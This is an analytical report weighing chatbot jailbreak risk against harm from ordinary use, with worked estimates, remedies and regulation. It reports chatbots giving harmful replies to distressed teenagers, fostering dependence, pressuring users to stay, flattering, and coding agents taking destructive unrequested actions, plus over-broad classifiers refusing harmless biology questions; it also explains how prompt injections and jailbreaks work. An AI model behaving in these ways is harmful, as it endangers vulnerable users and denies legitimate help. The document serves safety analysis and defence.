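| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.39 | 1 in 51,000 |

Two people could therefore agree on everything else in the example, including an uplift of 1 in 5,000, and still rank the harms in opposite orders because one thinks bad replies are ten times as dangerous as the other does.

The middle row is also a poor summary of the uncertainty. If the three rows are equally likely, the expected number of deaths is their average, 14.4, nearly four times the middle figure. The same is true of *u*. When an estimate could be too high or too low by some multiple, a team that uses its best guess will usually understate the expected harm, especially for the harm it knows least about.

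### Whether the inputs are plausible

Base rates limit only very loosely how many deaths bad replies could cause. Altman's estimate of 1,500 suicides a week among ChatGPT users assumed that these users accounted for 10% of suicides worldwide, Fortune (2025) reported. ChatGPT then had about 700 million weekly users, so among 100 million similar users of another product, about 11,000 would die by suicide every year, whatever its replies were like. The example's 3.9 deaths are about one in 2,900 of those. Even if bad replies were 100 times as dangerous as the example assumes, they would account for only 3.5% of the total, too little to notice in the statistics.

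Lawsuits give another rough check on the example, which implies around 30 deaths a year at ChatGPT's size. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) counted seven lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or harmful delusions, and many more have followed, so the example isn't absurdly high or low. But some of the claims may be wrong, and families who never look at the chat logs don't sue, so the number of lawsuits could be higher or lower than the true number of cases.

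The 5% is also an assumption. OpenAI scored its updated GPT-5 as compliant with its standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. It chose those conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, so the rate in ordinary use may well be below 5%. OpenAI also counts any reply that falls partly short of its standards as a failure, so a team that uses its definition of a bad reply should use a lower *c* than one that counts only dangerous replies.

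### Total harm and harm averted

The smaller problem is sometimes the better one to work on. Suppose the company can afford only one of two programmes that cost the same. One would halve the rate of bad replies, and the other would cut the share of attackers who get through from 10% to 2%.

Halving bad replies averts 1.95 deaths a year. The safeguards programme stops 16 of the 20 successful jailbreaks and averts 16,000*u* deaths a year. If *u* is 0.00015 (about 1 in 6,700), that is 2.4 deaths a year, and the order of priority depends on which question the company asks.

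| | Bad replies | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year now | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Deaths averted by the programme | 1.95 | 2.4 |

When *u* is between about 1 in 8,200 and 1 in 5,100, the design problem is larger but the safeguards programme saves more lives. Outside that range, the programme that addresses the larger problem also saves more lives. The range is narrow because the programmes are similarly effective, with the design programme removing 50% of its problem and the safeguards programme removing 80%. If the company could prevent only a tenth of its bad replies for the same money, the safeguards programme would save more lives at any *u* above about 1 in 41,000.

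Both programmes are within the range companies report. Since OpenAI reports a 65% cut in substandard replies about suicide and self-harm, halving them is realistic for a company that hasn't yet tried to reduce them. A company that has already made the easy fixes may find the next halving much more expensive. The team should then divide each programme's averted deaths by its cost before comparing the two programmes.

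The priority also changes once the first programme is complete. Suppose the company buys the safeguards programme and can then afford another. Cutting the share who get through by another four fifths, from 2% to 0.4%, would avert only 0.48 deaths, while halving bad replies would still avert 1.95. The company should therefore do the safeguards work first and the design work next. A safety team whose programme was chosen first can easily miss this, because that programme will still have a plan, staff and unfinished tasks.

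Experts have made one estimate of harm averted for the most feared kind of misuse. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology forecast the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% on the assumption that AI let half of non-experts synthesise influenza, and fell back to 0.4% if governments and companies also took protective measures. That reduction of 0.85 percentage points means at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year. The measures were that leading models would have to stay proprietary, their developers would have to defend them against jailbreaks, and companies that sell synthetic DNA would have to screen customers and orders by law. Because the specialists assessed these measures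 as a package, a developer can't tell from the forecast how many of those deaths its own classifier would prevent.

### Harms that aren't deaths, and harms to children

Counting only deaths leaves out most of the people a product hurts. If one in 1,000 of the example's bad replies led to a serious but nonfatal injury, there would be 390 such injuries a year. If 50 of these injuries are as bad as one death, they add the equivalent of 7.8 deaths, twice the number of actual deaths in the example. Counting fraud and harassment would raise the jailbreak total in the same way. Nobody can calculate from data how many injuries are as bad as one death, so the team should write down the number it used and check whether a different one would change the order.

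Children need a separate calculation because several of the inputs differ for them. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 47.1% reported at least one chatbot-related harm and 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to hurt themselves. Younger adolescents reported more harm. These self-reports don't establish what the chatbots said or whether anyone acted on it, but the figures are too high to ignore.

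The rate of bad replies may be higher for children too. According to another review, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, chatbots have become much better at responding when a simulated young user states a suicidal wish directly, but they do worse when the user only hints at it. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's tests, 44% of the replies to a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm were harmful, though this surely overstates the rate in ordinary use because the testers were looking for failures. If children made up 5% of the user-weeks in the worked example and got bad replies 44% of the time, they would receive about a third of all the bad replies. A repair aimed only at them might then avert nearly as much harm as a general one, at much lower cost. A child who dies also loses more years of life, and children can't meaningfully accept a risk for themselves.

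### Very large and irreversible losses

The example caps each attack at 1,000 deaths, but people who would put jailbreaks first worry mostly about larger attacks. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk of an epidemic caused by an individual or very small group who engineers a virus. By the paper's estimate, without further protections, future AI systems that could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning would raise the annual chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. A product responsible for 1% of that increase would add 120 expected deaths a year, about 30 times the example's total for bad replies.

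Righetti's 90% range for the higher figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths. Six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the work gave a median estimate of 8,000. Anterola and colleagues tried to turn companies' thresholds into numbers, but concluded that the evidence on biological risk was too thin to support a number. That caution is right for a regulator who would have to defend a legal limit in court. It is less useful for setting a budget, because a company that leaves biological misuse out of the calculation is in effect treating the risk as zero.

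Expected deaths also don't show whether the company can stop a loss partway through. If the company notices its design problem in June and repairs it, it prevents about half of that year's 3.9 deaths, but it can't stop an epidemic once one has started.

Jailbreaks themselves are often reversible, at least on a company's own servers. Clymer and colleagues used made-up inputs to simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak for a well-defended model. The danger took three months to rise above the acceptable limit, because attackers still had weeks or months of other work to do, so a developer that repaired the safeguards within a month would stay below the limit. A repair that takes weeks would be too late for an attack that takes only days, and a developer can't patch copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

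### Attackers and users who go elsewhere

If blocked attackers move on to weaker models, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* expects, only those who give up or get caught count as harm averted. If a share *d* of the blocked attackers go on to get equally good help somewhere else, the safeguards programme averts

16,000*u* × (1 − *d*)

deaths. At the uplift of 0.00015, the programme's advantage disappears once *d* reaches about 19%. So if even one blocked attacker in five succeeds with another product, the company would save more lives by repairing its replies.

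A company's safeguards matter more when attackers can get less help from other models. The company with the most capable model can assume that its rivals' models would help an attacker less. But if a company's model is no better than one anybody can download, blocking a determined attacker may prevent almost no harm, although its product still shouldn't be the easiest to misuse.

People who put structural failures first don't often mention that distressed users can leave too. Suppose the company halves its rate of bad replies from 5% to 2.5% by making the chatbot less warm, and some of its at-risk users move to a companion app where 15% of replies are bad. If a fifth of them move, the average rate across those who stay and those who leave is back to 5%. The company's own figures would still show that the rate had halved, because they don't include people who have left.

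### What each position predicts

People on each side of the dispute can usually explain any single incident. Their positions are easier to tell apart if they say in advance what they expect to happen.

| | Jailbreaks first | Structure first | No real contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harms that needed a bypass | A large share, at least among attempts at mass killing | A small share | Any share, but known and cheap defences would have stopped most of the bypasses |
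| A company improves only its jailbreak defences | Serious misuse falls across all products | Total harm hardly changes | Misuse falls, but companies improve only when they have a reason to |
| Companies with similar models earn money in different ways | They cause similar harm if their defences are equally strong | Those that depend on time spent cause more harm | They differ in both jailbreak resistance and ordinary-use harm |

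Public incident records can't establish what share of harms required a bypass, because the estimate ranges from 10% to 70% depending on the coding rules. They also provide little evidence about rare catastrophes. A fairer test of the jailbreaks-first position would count the seriously dangerous projects that developers block each year, and estimate how many of those would have gone ahead on a plain request without the safeguards. Developers could publish both numbers. If they found almost no such projects, the jailbreaks-first camp should lower its estimate of *A*.

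To see whether harm falls when only safeguards improve, researchers need a company that changes its jailbreak defences and nothing else. They also have to count misuse at its rivals, or they will count misuse that has moved there as prevented. "Safeguards" here means jailbreak defences, but many people would also use the word for OpenAI's update to GPT-5, which made the model respond better to people in distress. That update could help users who weren't trying to bypass anything, so if it saved lives, that would count in favour of the structure-first position.

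The business-model test is the most practical of the three because the products already exist. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* compared 25 consumer chatbots and found that all ten general assistants had a content policy on self-harm, but only seven of the 15 companion products did. A small pilot study, *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, presented ten bots with six bad ideas from imaginary troubled teenagers. The two companion bots endorsed the ideas 58% of the time on average, and the eight therapy bots 25% of the time.

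Both results fit the structure-first prediction, but neither comparison holds the model constant. Companion apps may run on cheaper models, and their makers may be smaller companies with fewer safety staff. Two companion bots are also far too few to represent the industry. The companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested complicate the prediction further. All of them make money mainly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, which tie revenue to engagement, yet they responded to departing users very differently.

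A better test would compare products that license the same model, such as a companion app that charges by the message and a counselling service that a school pays for by the year. If the companion app gave many more harmful replies to the same test conversations, the model couldn't explain the difference. Testers should also try the same jailbreaks on both products. A company that neglects both distressed users and jailbreak defences probably underspends on safety in general, as people who reject the contrast would expect.

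### Ranking first what is easiest to measure

Some of the inputs are far easier to measure than others. A company knows how many users it has, and with a toolkit like FAR.AI's, it can find out how often a fixed set of jailbreaks works. But it may have no measurement of how often a bad reply leads to a death, or how much a successful jailbreak adds to an attacker's chances. The company can show its board that a jailbreak success rate fell from 10% to 2%, but it has no such figure to show for an unmeasured harm, and people soon treat that harm as if it were zero.

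This bias can also favour structural failures. OpenAI can count distressed users every week, and a death with a grieving family and a chat log is much easier to picture than an attack that hasn't happened. Regulators have a similar problem. Hoffmann observes that many policies predict how harmful a model will be from its broad capabilities, often estimated from computing power, although harm so far has correlated only weakly with capability. Computing power is popular partly because officials can measure it.

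One safeguard against this is to give every unmeasured input a range and see which ranges could reverse the order. In the worked example, whether 8% or 12% of attackers get through matters little, because it moves the jailbreak total by only a fifth in either direction. The estimated danger of a bad reply, however, could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) similarly advises people who estimate the effects of AI on risk that asking experts about an input that barely varies adds little. The next research grant should go to measuring the inputs that could change the decision, even though the results will probably be less precise than those from another round of jailbreak tests.

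A team can also act before it has good numbers if one programme ranks higher at every value in both ranges. When neither does, it usually makes sense to fund the cheap parts of both programmes and measure the inputs that determine their order.

### How the order changes with the product

The same formulas give quite different answers for a companion app, a general assistant and a coding agent. Most losses from coding agents are financial, so the table below gives losses for all three products in dollars. A death counts as about $8.3 million, because Righetti treats 12,000 deaths as equivalent to roughly $100 billion. The inputs are again illustrative.

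| Product | Ordinary use | Yearly loss | Jailbreaks | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | 5 million weekly users, 1% a week with signs of suicidal planning, 15% bad replies, 1 in 100,000 of those fatal | $32.5 million | 20 attackers, half get through, uplift of 1 in a million to an attack that kills 1,000 | $0.08 million |
| General assistant | The worked example | $32.5 million | The worked example, with *u* at 0.00015 | $25 million |
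| Frontier coding agent | 2 million weekly users, a destructive mistake in 1 in 10,000 user-weeks, half of them avoidable losses of $5,000 | $26 million | 500 attackers, 10% get through, uplift of 1 in 1,000 to an attack that costs $1 billion | $50 million |

The companion app has a twentieth of the general assistant's users but causes as many deaths, because a larger share of its users are in trouble and its replies are worse. Its jailbreak total is negligible because an attacker could get little from its modest model that they couldn't find elsewhere. Its maker should start by improving the replies, and the first steps may be cheap. In the comparison of consumer chatbots, eight of the 15 companion products had no stated policy on self-harm, so their makers could begin by writing one and training the model to follow it. A companion app that produces sexual images of real people would need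 a separate line in the table.

For the general assistant, the two totals are too close to rank with any confidence. The order depends on how capable the model is and how many blocked attackers succeed elsewhere, and both can change with each new release. The company should repeat the calculation whenever it or a competitor launches a much stronger model, and whenever it adds a feature, such as long-term memory, that may make users more attached to the assistant.

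The coding agent looks like a clear case for working on jailbreaks, but if the company counted only distressed users, it would miss nearly all of the harm from the agent's ordinary use. That harm comes from deleted files, broken systems and actions that nobody asked for, all of which happen without an attacker. The agent's $50 million figure is believable but hard to check. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so an extra $50 million would be too small to detect.

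The design work could still come first when ranked by harm averted. Suppose the coding agent's jailbreak defences are already strong, and another year of work would reduce the share of attackers who get through only from 10% to 8%. That would avert $10 million in harm. Requiring the agent to ask before it deleted anything would avert $13 million if it prevented half of the agent's destructive mistakes, and it would probably cost much less.

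The calculation changes if the company plans to let people download the model, because they can then strip out its safeguards. Anterola and colleagues account for this by multiplying the harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers and can be higher for one that people can download. If every attacker got through, the coding agent's expected loss from misuse would rise from $50 million to $500 million a year, and spending on jailbreak defences after the release couldn't reduce it. The company would have to weigh that loss against the open model's benefits before releasing it.

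## How to choose a remedy and check that it worked

Once a company has decided which harm to reduce first, it can block the technique somebody used, change the product so that the same technique or conversation does less damage, or change what it rewards its staff for. Governments and courts can also change the company's incentives by changing what it is liable for.

| Remedy | Cost | Speed | Who can do it | How it fails |
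|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a known technique | Staff time, and harmless requests refused | Days to weeks | The developer | Attackers reword the prompt, and harm that needs no attacker continues |
| Change the product | Lost features and users, and distress among people who relied on the old version | Weeks to months | The developer, or a business that builds on its model | Users get round the change or move to another product |
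| Change rewards or liability | Slower launches, legal and compliance costs | Months to years | The board, lawmakers, regulators and courts | Companies comply on paper, or can't pay |

### Blocking a technique

Anthropic took about two weeks to block the technique in the Amazon report, and the fix led to more refusals of harmless coding requests. But in the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards by moving staff from other teams. A company without such a team would probably need much longer.

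A broad block is quicker to build than a precise one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked and passed to a weaker model. It then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with expert advice, and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, the new version blocked about 85% fewer biology requests. If the requests it now lets through are all harmless, then at least about 85% of those the old version blocked were harmless. The old version had blocked people trying to understand their symptoms or lab results.

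Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches the dangerous requests, but gives no figure for how many it misses. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better separating dangerous requests from harmless ones and how much from looser rules.

### Prompt injection and the limits of filters

In a prompt injection, the attack enters through text, but the damage depends on what the product has permission to do. This matters most for agents, which can send email or make purchases on a user's behalf.

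David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, compares prompt injection with an older attack in which someone types text into a web form and the site's database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by marking which part is the command and which part is only data. A language model has no such division because it receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's web page as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next, so the NCSC thinks there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection.

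OpenAI has similarly said that prompt injection attacks on AI browsers may never be fully solved (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). It still uses an automated attacker to look for them and patches what it finds, as described in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025).

Good prompt injections are hard to filter because they look like ordinary correspondence. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective attacks now resemble confidence tricks played on employees. To catch one, a filter has to detect a lie, often without the facts needed to check it. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that worked in half of tests. The NCSC is especially wary of lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword a request endlessly.

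Both organisations therefore recommend limiting what a deceived agent can do. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker whose employer assumes some customers will lie and uses software to cap refunds. In a made-up example, 1,000 people try to trick a refund agent and a filter stops 99% of them. If the agent can refund each person up to $5,000, the ten who get through could take $50,000. A $50 cap would limit them to $500. To achieve the same reduction without the cap, the filter would have to stop 99.99%. The cap also works against new techniques, because ordinary software enforces it regardless of what the customer tells the agent.

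For theft of information, an attacker needs the agent to have three kinds of access at once: private data, content from strangers, and a way to send something out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents that kind of theft, at some cost to the user:

- An agent that browses the web while logged out of the user's accounts has little to steal, but it can't check the user's bookings.
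- An agent that reads only documents written by trusted staff gives strangers no way in, but it can't deal with customers' emails.
- An agent that can write messages but not send them can't pass anything on by itself. The user has to read and send each one.

The NCSC recommends a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads something from an outside party, it should have only the permissions that party would have. A company wouldn't let a stranger use its payment system, so its agent shouldn't be able to use that system while reading a stranger's email.

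Some agents need all three kinds of access to be useful. When ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation, OpenAI's software either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for permission. These requests have to be rare, because someone who approves 50 harmless transfers a day will probably approve the next one without reading it.

A business that deploys an agent can set most of these limits without waiting for the developer. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* warns such businesses about untrusted text and the tools they connect. The NCSC also tells them to log what their agents do, because an attacker will usually need several tries, and the failed ones may appear in the logs before one succeeds. The NCSC suggests that a business that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not have a good use for a language model.

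Permission limits do much less against jailbreaks that extract dangerous knowledge, because the harm lies in the text of the reply. Once the model has answered, the attacker has that text, so the developer still needs refusal training and classifiers.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

The best available evidence about remedies for harm from ordinary use comes from changes companies made to live products. Researchers can treat such a change as a natural experiment if it affects some people but not others who are otherwise similar.

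On 25 November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Teenagers can still use the platform to make videos and stories, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would identify minors. Those questions were reasonable, since *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, describes the platform's age checks as weak and easy to pass with a false birth date. The study also cites reports of teenagers using the app for up to seven hours a day.

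No published study appears to have measured whether the ban left minors better or worse off. Researchers could have done a fairly simple one by surveying 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds who used the app, before the ban and again three months later, and comparing the changes. Both groups would have gone through the same winter, but only the younger one was supposed to lose its chats. If distress fell by four points among the 17-year-olds and by three among the 18-year-olds, researchers could credit the ban with at most about one point of the improvement. Teenagers who had lied about their age would need a separate analysis.

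The study would also have had to account for a similar closure at Meta. According to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*, Meta announced soon afterwards that it would close access for teenagers until it had a revised version ready. Teenagers who had left one service for the other may therefore have lost both.

Some users in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) wanted sensible limits for minors, and one said that a bot had continued with sexual content after learning that the user was underage. Others had used companion apps to get through hard times and said that total restrictions removed a way of coping. They asked for time to adjust and for alternatives, which a company could provide at little cost.

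### Parental controls and age prediction

ChatGPT's protections for teenagers have had at least one before-and-after test. OpenAI announced parental controls and plans for age prediction in September 2025, and in August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a stricter default for users under 18. Researchers at the campaign group Common Sense Media posed as teenagers and sent more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch.

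Some of the protections worked. KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused romantic and sexual role-play, and that its answers in a crisis were generally shorter and better in substance. But ChatGPT still behaved like a friend. When a tester said that other friends thought the tester talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied in part, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

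ChatGPT referred testers to outside help less often after the teen version launched. Three child psychiatrists picked out 201 prompts that should produce a crisis response. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that ChatGPT gave a hotline number for 33% of them before the launch and 23% afterwards. Mentions of a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. If the testers sent each prompt once, a ten-point fall is slightly more than chance would usually produce. The teen version may not have caused the fall, since OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the meantime. Sending the same prompts from adult accounts both times would have helped separate the effect of the teen version from that of any model change.

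The result for parental alerts is in dispute. Testers linked about a dozen teen accounts to parents' accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. Engadget reports that no alerts were sent, while the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) mentions "only a handful". OpenAI replied that alerts can take several hours to start working after a parent links an account, so much of the testing may have ended before alerts were working. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, the testers answered that OpenAI had confirmed beforehand that the teen features were fully launched. But a fully launched feature can still take hours to start on a newly linked account. Repeating the test on accounts linked a week earlier would easily settle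 the dispute.

Both sides have a stake in this. The OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute that ran the tests, and Common Sense Media sponsored the California law that the testers say ChatGPT would fail to meet. Neither side has published how often real parents of teenagers in danger get an alert in time to help, which is the most important measure.

Age prediction decides which users get these protections. In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, Vaishnavi J (2025) asks how accurate it has to be when a mistake can treat a 13-year-old as an adult. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and the system recognises 90% of them but also mistakes 5% of adults for minors. It would restrict 90 minors and 45 adults, and miss ten minors. OpenAI has promised to apply the teen rules when it is unsure, which means it will miss fewer minors but restrict more adults.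 Those adults then have to prove their age, and Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Transformer for *Child safety vs privacy* that every way of doing so invades privacy.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it after protests, and retired it in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analysed 61,846 posts on X from the campaign to keep it. Some users quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression, and described losing it as losing a friend. We can't tell from these posts how many people were worse off, because people glad to see GPT-4o go had little reason to use the campaign's hashtag.

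Many of the protesters said that newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* by running 14 scripted conversations five times on each of three models. The table compares GPT-4o with GPT-5-mini, which free users were getting by then.

| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
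| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The models differed more on individual scripts than on average. In the script about a minor who self-harmed, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for recognising the crisis early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But in a script about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-4o scored 9.68. A company that tracked only one of these measures would have judged the replacement a success or a failure depending on which it chose.

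The empathy result deserves less confidence. A language model assigned the scores, using a tool that Keeman and Keeman's own company built. All three models also scored so close to the top that the tool may have been unable to detect a difference users could feel.

Nobody has published a measure of how users' lives changed. OpenAI could probably still attempt one, because in August 2025 it restored GPT-4o only for paying customers. Paying and free users differ in many ways, but the company could compare how each group's signs of distress changed. GPT-4o's official retirement in February 2026 is a worse starting point, because many distressed users had already partly lost the model by then. Wu notes that OpenAI had been switching sensitive conversations to other models since September 2025, regardless of which model the user had chosen.

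### Liability, and companies that can't pay

*The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, Pierre and Simpson, 2026) discusses the chatbot lawsuits and two jury verdicts against Meta. In it, Frances argues that only liability will make AI companies more responsible, because their lobbyists have defeated regulation. This view was too pessimistic about lawmakers, since California has since passed another chatbot law with OpenAI's endorsement. The Character.AI case suggests that liability can work before any verdict, because the company closed its chats to minors while families were suing it. In early 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle several of those cases.

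The same company also shows how liability fails. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and hoped to sell itself by early December. According to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*, it had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month and wanted to use the bankruptcy to resolve all the claims against it together. Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets* (2026) reports that the company plans to close the platform if no buyer will keep it running. Families with pending claims may then get little, and the records that researchers need could become much harder to obtain.

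A company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of being sued for more than that doesn't deter it further. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company worth $75 million runs a 1% risk of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but the expected cost to the company is only $750,000, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Liability will therefore work best on rich companies and moderate harms. It offers weak protection against harm from a small company's companion app, or from any jailbreak that could help to kill thousands of people. Compulsory insurance would help with the small company, but probably not with an attack too large for any insurer to cover.

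### What the rules require

Lawmakers can also require precautions before anybody is hurt. The main rules divide fairly neatly between the two kinds of failure.

| Rule | Status | Main requirements | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Companion chatbots must have a published protocol for suicidal users, and must remind known minors to take a break every three hours | Harm from ordinary use |
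| California's Adam's Law | Signed in September 2026, in force from July 2027 | Includes crisis referrals, parental alerts and age assurance | Harm to minors from ordinary use |
| China's rules on human-like interaction services | In force since 15 July 2026 | In the December 2025 draft: no designing for addiction, a reminder after two hours, and a human to take over in a suicide crisis | Harm from ordinary use, including a company's design goals |
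| EU AI Act, ban on harmful manipulation | Applies since 2 February 2025 | No purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm | Manipulative design |
| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable general-purpose models | Apply since 2 August 2025 | Adversarial testing, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports | Mostly jailbreaks and other misuse |
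| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | In force since 1 January 2026 | Large developers must publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, and report critical incidents | Catastrophic misuse, and some company procedures |

SB 243 regulates what a chatbot shows its users but does little to change the company's incentives, beyond letting injured users sue. Legislators dropped an earlier provision against unpredictable rewards that keep people coming back. The three-hour reminder will reach few people if they use companion chatbots as they use ChatGPT, since OpenAI told Engadget that under 2% of teenage users spend more than three hours on it at a stretch. China's draft went further because it covered the goals a company may design a chatbot to serve.

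The EU ban fits a companion app that pressures users who try to leave, provided that a regulator can show significant harm. It fits less well with flattery that emerged from training on user ratings, because a company can deny that the flattery was purposeful. A related provision on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability, doesn't use the word "purposeful" and may be easier to apply to products for children.

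The frontier rules leave a gap in the other direction. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so a design flaw that killed 60 users in separate incidents would not count. The act also sets no minimum level of jailbreak resistance, so a company can publish a plan, follow it, and still sell a product that is easy to jailbreak.

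### Checking the result

A safety team should write its test of a remedy before the remedy goes live. The product changes above suggest what to include:

1. **One main outcome and a date.** GPT-4o's replacement looks better or worse depending on the measure, so the team has to choose one before it sees the results.
2. **Ordinary and hostile users.** Testers who only demanded sexual role-play would have passed ChatGPT for Teens. Those who chatted like a lonely teenager found a problem. A test of ordinary use alone would have missed the settings that testers found easy to turn off.
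3. **A comparison group.** The team can delay the change for some users, or run the same test on accounts the change doesn't affect.
4. **Harm that has moved elsewhere.**
5. **Legitimate requests refused.**
6. **The result that would reverse the priority.**

Displaced harm won't appear in the company's own figures, but research on Reddit offers some guidance on finding it. After Reddit banned certain communities, some members moved to a rival called Voat. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) found that activity on Voat and talk about moving there didn't always rise together, so a team that only reads posts about leaving could badly misjudge how many people left. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026) follows people who kept the same username on both sites, which is better evidence but leaves out those who stopped instead of moving. For a chatbot, the team could recruit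 a few thousand consenting users before the change and ask them afterwards which products they use.

A company should track the number of refusals as well as the rate. In the earlier worked example, a chatbot company with 100 million users could buy safeguards that avert an expected 2.4 deaths a year. If those safeguards wrongly refused one request per user per year, the company would refuse about 42 million harmless requests for each death averted. That may well be worth it when most refusals are a minor nuisance. It's harder to justify if the people refused are nurses, or are asking about a medicine they have just taken.

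The same example shows how to set a reversal point. The company put safeguards first because it expected them to cut the share of attackers who get through from 10% to 2%. The rival programme, which would halve bad replies, would avert 1.95 deaths. Safeguards should stay first only if the share falls to 3.5% or lower. If one in ten blocked attackers succeeds with another product, the share must fall to about 2.8% or lower.

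The test also has to be large enough to tell these figures apart. If two of 100 simulated attackers get through, the true share could still be as high as 6%, so the company wouldn't know whether it had chosen correctly. If ten of 500 get through, the share is probably no higher than 3.4%, which is just good enough if no attackers go elsewhere.

If a trial suggested that bad replies were ten times as deadly as the company had assumed, halving the number of bad replies should come first, even if the safeguards work perfectly. The team should give these thresholds to an auditor before testing starts, because the people who ran the winning programme will have a strong incentive to argue for different ones afterwards.
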